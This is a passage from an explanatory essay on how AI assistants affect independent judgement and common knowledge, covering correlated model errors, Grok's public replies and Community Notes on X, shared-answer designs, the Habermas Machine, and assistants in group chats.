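Independent sources can also make a majority more accurate, even when nobody wants to match the others. Suppose three people must each judge whether the closure will make the street safer, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three copy one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The same is true if only two copy it, because their shared answer is always the majority answer.

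The advantage of independent judgement grows with the size of the group. If each person is right 70% of the time and judges independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in a group of three, 83.7% in a group of five, and 95% in a group of fifteen. A shared source that is right 80% of the time would therefore be more accurate than the majority of three independent judges but less accurate than the majority of five.

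The *Condorcet jury theorem* describes when a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions: each judge must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Correlated errors can even make the majority less accurate than a single judge, according to *Bridging Dependence* (2026). For example, if three judges are each wrong 30% of the time, and exactly two are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is wrong 45% of the time.

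### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Answers given privately can still share the same errors. If Ana and Ben each hear from an assistant that the side streets will get 360 more cars, they may count this as two opinions when both answers come from the same consultants. Any mistake by the consultants would then mislead both of them, and they would lack the common ground that a public source would have given them. Similarly, if assistants make people's political views more alike, the resulting agreement is weaker evidence that the views are right than independent agreement would be.

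In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how independent AI models are from one another by asking three older ones (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. By the standard formula, three sources with errors that similar are worth about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3.

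The 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the gap between a model's probability and what happened, and what happened is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had influenced the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that models can also agree simply because some questions are easy and others hard. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would have expected.

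*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of nine AI models. The majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. Differences in how difficult the items were explained about 7% of that gap, and no more than about a third on a finer measure, so difficulty doesn't account for most of the shared errors. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

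None of this shows that people pick up the models' errors. Spiro looked for signs of this in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the forecasts the models later produced, but no more than would be expected if people were getting closer to the truth. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and the crowd's later forecasts came only about two months after ChatGPT's release. The crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, so it had little reason to follow them.

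### When AI help makes errors less alike

In a Chinese teaching hospital, a shared AI system had the opposite effect to the one the jury theorem might lead us to fear. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had 336 medical trainees judge whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to get AI help during a training workshop, during the diagnosis itself, in both or in neither. They then calculated how well every possible committee of three would have done by majority vote.

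| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, a committee's vote was less than three percentage points more accurate than a single trainee, because the trainees tended to misread the same scans. With AI help during diagnosis, voting added more than seven points. The AI got 25 of the 30 scans right (83.3%), which removed many of the errors that beginners share, and the trainees didn't simply copy it, disagreeing with it about two thirds of the time when it was wrong. Committees that had help in both training and diagnosis were more accurate than the AI itself. Committees benefited less from help in training alone, which made individuals more accurate but left their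 votes slightly further below the accuracy that independent errors would have given.

People without a common source can still make the same mistakes, and a good common source can correct them, but only if it is right where people are wrong. Spiro found some sign that the models overestimated the same kinds of events that forecasters had overestimated before ChatGPT. If so, using the models would reinforce a shared error. But he could compare only five categories of question, so the pattern may be due to chance.

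### Ideas that come out alike

There is clearer evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike, though the effect depends on how they use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar things to different users.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares creative metaphors that native and non-native speakers of English wrote without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when it only polished the writers' own. Yet AI-supplied ideas generally earned individual writers higher ratings, so each writer had a reason to use them even though they made the metaphors less varied overall.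 According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan found a similar conflict among decision-makers who share a scoring rule. The rule can look best to each of them and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent evaluators would.

Texts can also become more alike while the ideas in them don't. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared programs entered in contests on Kaggle, a data-science site. The code had become more similar in its wording, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had. Studies that measure only how similar people's wording is may therefore exaggerate how similar their thinking has become.

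### Using both

Varied private information is most useful for estimates, forecasts, diagnoses and the search for new ideas, where errors can cancel out or one person's good idea can serve everyone. The variety has to come from different evidence or ways of thinking, and somebody has to combine the results. For simple judgements, a vote or an average is enough, and the group can skip the long discussion it would need to pool its facts.

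People need a common reference for dates, rules and definitions, and for any action worth taking only if others take it too. One notice that everyone has seen would be much more useful than fifteen independent guesses at the date of the hearing. Even a vote among independent judges needs a common reference, since they must all answer the same question by the same day.

A group can have both independent estimates and shared information if it collects the estimates first. The clerk could publicly ask residents for estimates of the extra traffic, due Monday, and specify exactly which streets count. Residents would send her their figures without seeing one another's or the consultants' forecast. At Thursday's hearing, she could read out the residents' average alongside the forecast. The residents' estimates would be as independent as their sources allowed, and everyone in the room would have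 the same two numbers to argue about.

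## How could AI answers be made part of common knowledge?

When the clerk reads out two figures at the hearing, everyone in the room can see that the others hear them too. An assistant's answer has no audience like this, but the company that runs the assistant could give it one, or could tell the user what other people have seen. Some such designs already exist, and researchers have looked most closely at the public replies that xAI's assistant Grok posts on the social network X.

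### Asking Grok in front of other people

Suppose Ben posts on X that the hearing is on Thursday, and Ana tags Grok in a reply to ask whether this is true. Grok answers below her question. Both can read the answer and expect the other to read it, so for them it comes close to a shared basis in Clark's sense. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025 and found that users often call on Grok in this way to settle political arguments.

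Few other people see these answers. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the feature's first twelve weeks and found that the median reply from Grok got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. If 10,000 people read Ben's post and 44 of them see Grok's answer, that is fewer than one reader in 200. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than a public one.

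Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in the threads they studied, so a few replies must reach far more people than most do. But Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversation. This matters for common ground because a reply is one of the few signs that somebody has read the answer.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* suggests that Grok and a handful of other AI systems are restoring a shared reality. With audiences this small, Grok can do so mainly by giving many people similar answers, which makes their beliefs more alike without telling them that they agree.

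X has another system, Community Notes, that is better suited to creating common knowledge. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and X displays a note on a post once contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. People who then see the post also see the note, and can assume that other readers do too. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026.

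| | Grok's replies | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Where readers find them | In the thread, below the question | On the post itself |
| Share of these posts that had one | At least 83% | 3.3% |
| Typical wait | 59 seconds after the question | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |
| Can publicly confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for accurate information. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. Its verdicts aren't always right, but Wack and Warren cite a study in which they matched those of professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post was *not* misleading, and X's rules kept all of them off the posts. So X can show everybody that a post is misleading but not that a doubted post is accurate. Each person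 who doubts an accurate post has to ask Grok or come across someone else's question.

Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, the more public system. In a working paper covered by the publication Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. If Grok caused the shortfall, its many answers, each seen by hardly anyone, displaced some notes that everybody would have seen. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to end up with a displayed note, but that doesn't rule out a decline across all posts.

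X also began letting AI write notes in September 2025, and by January AI systems were writing about 18% of the notes that contributors rated helpful, according to Indicator. In a three-month field test that Human Progress describes, an AI writer searched the web and X before drafting each note. AI-written notes probably come closer than any other existing product to making an AI answer public information, because people who often disagree vet the AI's text and everyone who views the post sees the same words.

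People can read the same answer without all accepting it. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which responses to a fact-check split along party lines when participants knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. If Ana knows that Ben distrusts Grok, she can't treat its answer as common ground with him, even though he has read it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that a chatbot's perceived political leaning made no difference to how well it lowered trust in false headlines, so the split may have more to do with Grok's reputation than with politics in general.

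Asking in public also has drawbacks for the person who asks. Bobek and colleagues found that 77% of users called on Grok only once, and suggest that some may worry about how it looks to rely on AI in front of others. Someone with an embarrassing question will prefer a private chat. Subscription fees can also keep people out. In March 2026, X restricted public questions to paying subscribers, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026), though Wack and Warren say that by October the limit applied only at times of high demand.

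Publishing summaries of an assistant's answers can show people some of what others were told. Indicator built a public dashboard of the posts that people most often ask Grok to check, with the number of requests and Grok's median reply for each. If enough people know the dashboard exists, it could give them a shared reference in place of hundreds of scattered answers.

### The same opening for everyone

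An assistant could give everyone the same few facts first, then the tailored part. Ana's answer about the street plan would open with three facts under a heading such as "Everyone who asks about this plan sees this", followed by two facts about deliveries under "Chosen for you". Ben would get the same opening, then two facts about air quality. This *common edition* is still only an idea, so claims about its effects rest on reasoning, not evidence.

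Ana and Ben learn from the heading that anyone who asked got the same facts, which they wouldn't know if their answers had just happened to match. For the heading to be true, someone has to write the opening once and store it, because an assistant that writes a new answer each time will vary it even when the question is the same.

The common opening also has to be the same across companies. One from OpenAI doesn't help Ana if Ben uses Gemini. The natural publisher would be the council or the local newspaper, and every assistant would quote its text word for word. But that would give the publisher the power to decide which three facts to include. And since people tend to rely too heavily on what they know everyone has seen, the opening should include only dates, rules and definitions, not forecasts.

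Ana can't tell from even a perfect heading whether Ben has asked, so the edition would also need to show how many households have opened it. Suppose the count on Wednesday is 24 of the street's 30 households. Excluding Ana's own, 23 of the other 29 have opened it, so there is a 79% chance that a given neighbour has seen the date. That is above the two thirds she needs, and neighbours who see the count can reason the same way about her.

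This is harder when households check the count at different times. If Ana looked on Monday, when only six households had opened the edition, the count gave her good reason to stay at home. Ben may see the higher count on Wednesday, but he can't be sure that Ana checked again. A newspaper doesn't have this problem, because its readers have a rough idea of its circulation before they open it. To solve it, the assistant could send the latest count on the evening before the hearing to every household that had opened the edition.

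Counts can also identify individuals. If Ana mentions the plan to Ben and the count goes from six to seven a minute later, she knows Ben was the seventh. An assistant could publish counts only above some minimum and only in steps of ten, though on a street of 30 that leaves little to publish. It should not count the tailored parts of answers, since "one person asked about passes for disabled residents" may identify the neighbour who uses a wheelchair.

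Users might dislike the shared opening, since they use an assistant partly because its answers fit them, and three of Ana's five facts would no longer be chosen for her. They may not mind, if Wang and colleagues are right that chatbots already tailor more than users want. A more practical worry is that people will skip the opening, as they skip terms and conditions. If Ana suspects that Ben skips it, the heading is of little use to her. That is a reason to keep the opening very short, perhaps just the date of the hearing and how to object.

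### An answer with a permanent address

ChatGPT and other assistants already let users create a public link to a conversation. Unlike a private answer, an answer with a permanent link would be a fixed text that two people could look at together and check later.

The link creates common ground only if people can see one another getting it. If Ben emails it to each neighbour separately, they have shared knowledge of its contents, but they can't see that the others have it. If he posts it in the neighbours' group chat, they can. The link also saves the neighbours from having to trust Ben's memory of what his assistant told him.

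Links to answers won't help much if every answer has its own page. If 2,000 residents ask about the plan and the assistant creates 2,000 public pages, most pages will have a single reader. The assistant would have to send similar questions to one page that shows its date and a history of changes, as Wikipedia articles do. A resident who notices that the page leaves out the disabled pass could then get it corrected for everyone who reads it later, a form of civic oversight that private answers make difficult.

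It is hard to make an answer permanent because the post it refers to can disappear. When Wack and Warren rechecked in August 2026 the posts that users had questioned in January and February, 11.5% were no longer available because they had been deleted, made private or removed. An answer such as "yes, this is true" is of little use once nobody can see what "this" was. A permanent answer has to restate the claim it is about and keep a copy of its sources.

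The question usually poses more of a privacy risk than the answer. Ben's question may mention his son's asthma, but his neighbours need only a date and a place from the answer. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, after personal ones turned up in search results. A safer link would leave out the question and everything the assistant tailored to the person who asked.

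### Telling people what other people know

An assistant could also report what people in general know, instead of what Ben was told. Suppose the council surveys 100 randomly chosen residents of a large district, and 80 of them know about the hearing. The true share is then probably between 72% and 88%. Even 72% is above two thirds, so Ana would have good reason to think that a given resident knows.

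But Ben will come only if he expects others to, so Ana also needs to know whether he has heard the figure. If her assistant gives it to her privately, she can't tell, just as the mother who didn't want her child to be the only one without a phone couldn't tell from the school's private letter what other parents had been told. The assistant should therefore also say who else has access to the figure, as in "80% of residents know about the hearing, and the council has published this figure on its noticeboard". Where people are only afraid of disapproval, the figure alone may be enough, as it was for the married men in Saudi Arabia.

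Assistants that search the web can already quote a poll when a user asks for one. Offering polls as a standing feature, whenever a decision depends on other people, is only a proposal. The main obstacle is a lack of data, because pollsters often ask people what they think but less often what they know, and they hardly ever survey a single street.

People may already have a fair idea of the overall pattern of an AI's answers. Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok rates the claims people ask it about as true. The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range, which includes the actual figure of 51.4%. The respondents may have had some insight, or they may have guessed about half because they had no idea. Either way, knowing the overall share doesn't tell anyone what Grok said about a particular post.

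A false report of what others think could do more harm than a false fact about the street, because Ana can't check her neighbours' thoughts the way she can check the street. People's beliefs about others can also shift on thin evidence, as they did after short chats with a bot in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Suppose 40 of the 100 parents at the school would hold off buying a phone if at least half of the others did, and the school falsely announces that 80 will. The 40 hold off, soon notice how few they are, and buy phones after all. They then have little reason to believe the school when it has a true figure to report.

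An assistant should name the survey it relies on, give its date, sample and question, and say so when no survey exists. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

True reports can also push people to conform. If only 30 of the 100 parents want to hold off on phones, those 30 will learn from an accurate figure that they are outnumbered, and some will give up a choice they could have made alone. The radios in Burkina Faso may have had a similar effect on women who wanted to use contraception. Reporting what people know puts less pressure on them than reporting what they want. Telling Ana that most residents have heard about Thursday helps her decide whether to go and leaves her free to say what she likes there.

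### The Habermas Machine

Instead of reporting on a group from outside, an AI system can work for the group directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through communication. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it worked:

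1. The members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted a set of statements for the whole group, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicted, from what each member had written, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if counting the votes in an election, and put the most successful drafts forward.
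5. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to produce new statements, and the members ranked those too. At the end, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

A round on one question took about 15 minutes. The counting in step 4 favours compromises. Suppose the three drafts about the street are to close it, leave it open, or close it only during school hours. The model predicts that Ben would rank closing first, school hours second and leaving it open last. It predicts the reverse order for Carla, and predicts that Ana would rank school hours first, leaving it open second and closing last. Each draft is one person's favourite, but the school-hours draft wins because two of the three people prefer it to closing the street and two prefer it to leaving the street open. Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated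 election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who took minutes rather than seconds to produce theirs. Members approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups ended up less divided than they began. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it gave minority views somewhat more weight. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demographically representative UK sample and got similar results.

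The "common ground" that Tessler and colleagues' machine finds is a statement that people agree on, whereas common ground in Clark's sense can include a disagreement. The procedure does create some common ground in Clark's sense, because all members see the winning statement and know that the others have ranked it too. But these results cover how much people liked the statements and where they stood on the issue. They don't show whether members could say more accurately afterwards what the others knew or thought.

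The machine also doesn't help when people have different facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for agreement among people who are already informed. Ana, Ben and Carla, with their seven facts each, could all endorse a statement in favour of leaving the street open, and the facts that would have changed their minds would never come up.

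A more basic objection is that seeking agreement can pressure people to conform. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the free exchange Habermas had in mind, since he didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Pol.is, an online tool older than the Habermas Machine, avoids some of this pressure. Participants vote on one another's statements, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and disagree. For people who need to know where others stand, seeing these disagreements may be more useful than reading a paragraph that most of them can accept.

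Later work has looked for ways to involve more people or to ask less of them. In the 2026 comparison with deliberative polls, participants only had to talk to an AI model, but they never heard one another. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with a fast AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back, and it proposes AI representatives that deliberate in their place. That would save Ana time. But if her representative and Ben's reach an understanding without them, neither will know what the other has accepted until they read a report, and each will still wonder whether the other has read it.

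### An assistant in the group chat

The simplest way to let several people see an answer is to put the assistant where they already talk. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT, where several people share a conversation with the assistant. If Ana asks about the plan, all the members get the same answer, can see who else is in the chat, and can scroll back to the answer later. Those who respond to it show that they have read it. Within the group, a group chat comes closer than the other designs to the clerk reading out the date.

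In *Newsroom AI agents should help people talk about the news* (2026), Robin Kwong predicts that news organizations will start putting AI agents into their own community channels and forums in 2027. He wants these agents to do more than answer questions, such as add context, suggest a question that opens a discussion, and refer back to members' earlier points. Kwong reports no trial, so the case for his agents rests on argument and on older experience with groups. Groups find hidden facts more often when members exchange what they know before they say what they want, and an agent could ask members for the facts first.

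Kwong also worries that general-purpose assistants will displace the person in each group who is always keen to explain things. On Ana's street, that may be the neighbour who knows which residents are aware of the hearing. An agent that only answers questions wouldn't find that out.

A group assistant also has to keep secrets. If it draws on what Ben has told it in private, it may mention his son's asthma to the whole street. At launch, ChatGPT's group chats didn't use members' personal memories. That prevents such leaks, but it also stops the assistant from telling Ana that Ben already knows about the hearing. An assistant that did use those memories could first ask Ben privately whether he wants the others to know. Kwong's agents would also pass ideas for new stories back to journalists, so members would need to know what leaves the chat. Otherwise the careful ones will stop talking or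 go back to asking in private.

Group chats create common knowledge within small groups but not between them. Kwong's historical example shows how a news organization could connect the groups. From 1941 to 1965, Canada's Farm Radio Forum sent a weekly discussion guide to about 1,600 local groups, each with a convener and a secretary. The groups reported back, and the next week's broadcast included some of their reports. Each group could hear what others had concluded and knew that the other groups were listening to the same programme. A newsroom could use its agents to collect what each group is willing to share, then publish it where all the groups can read it.
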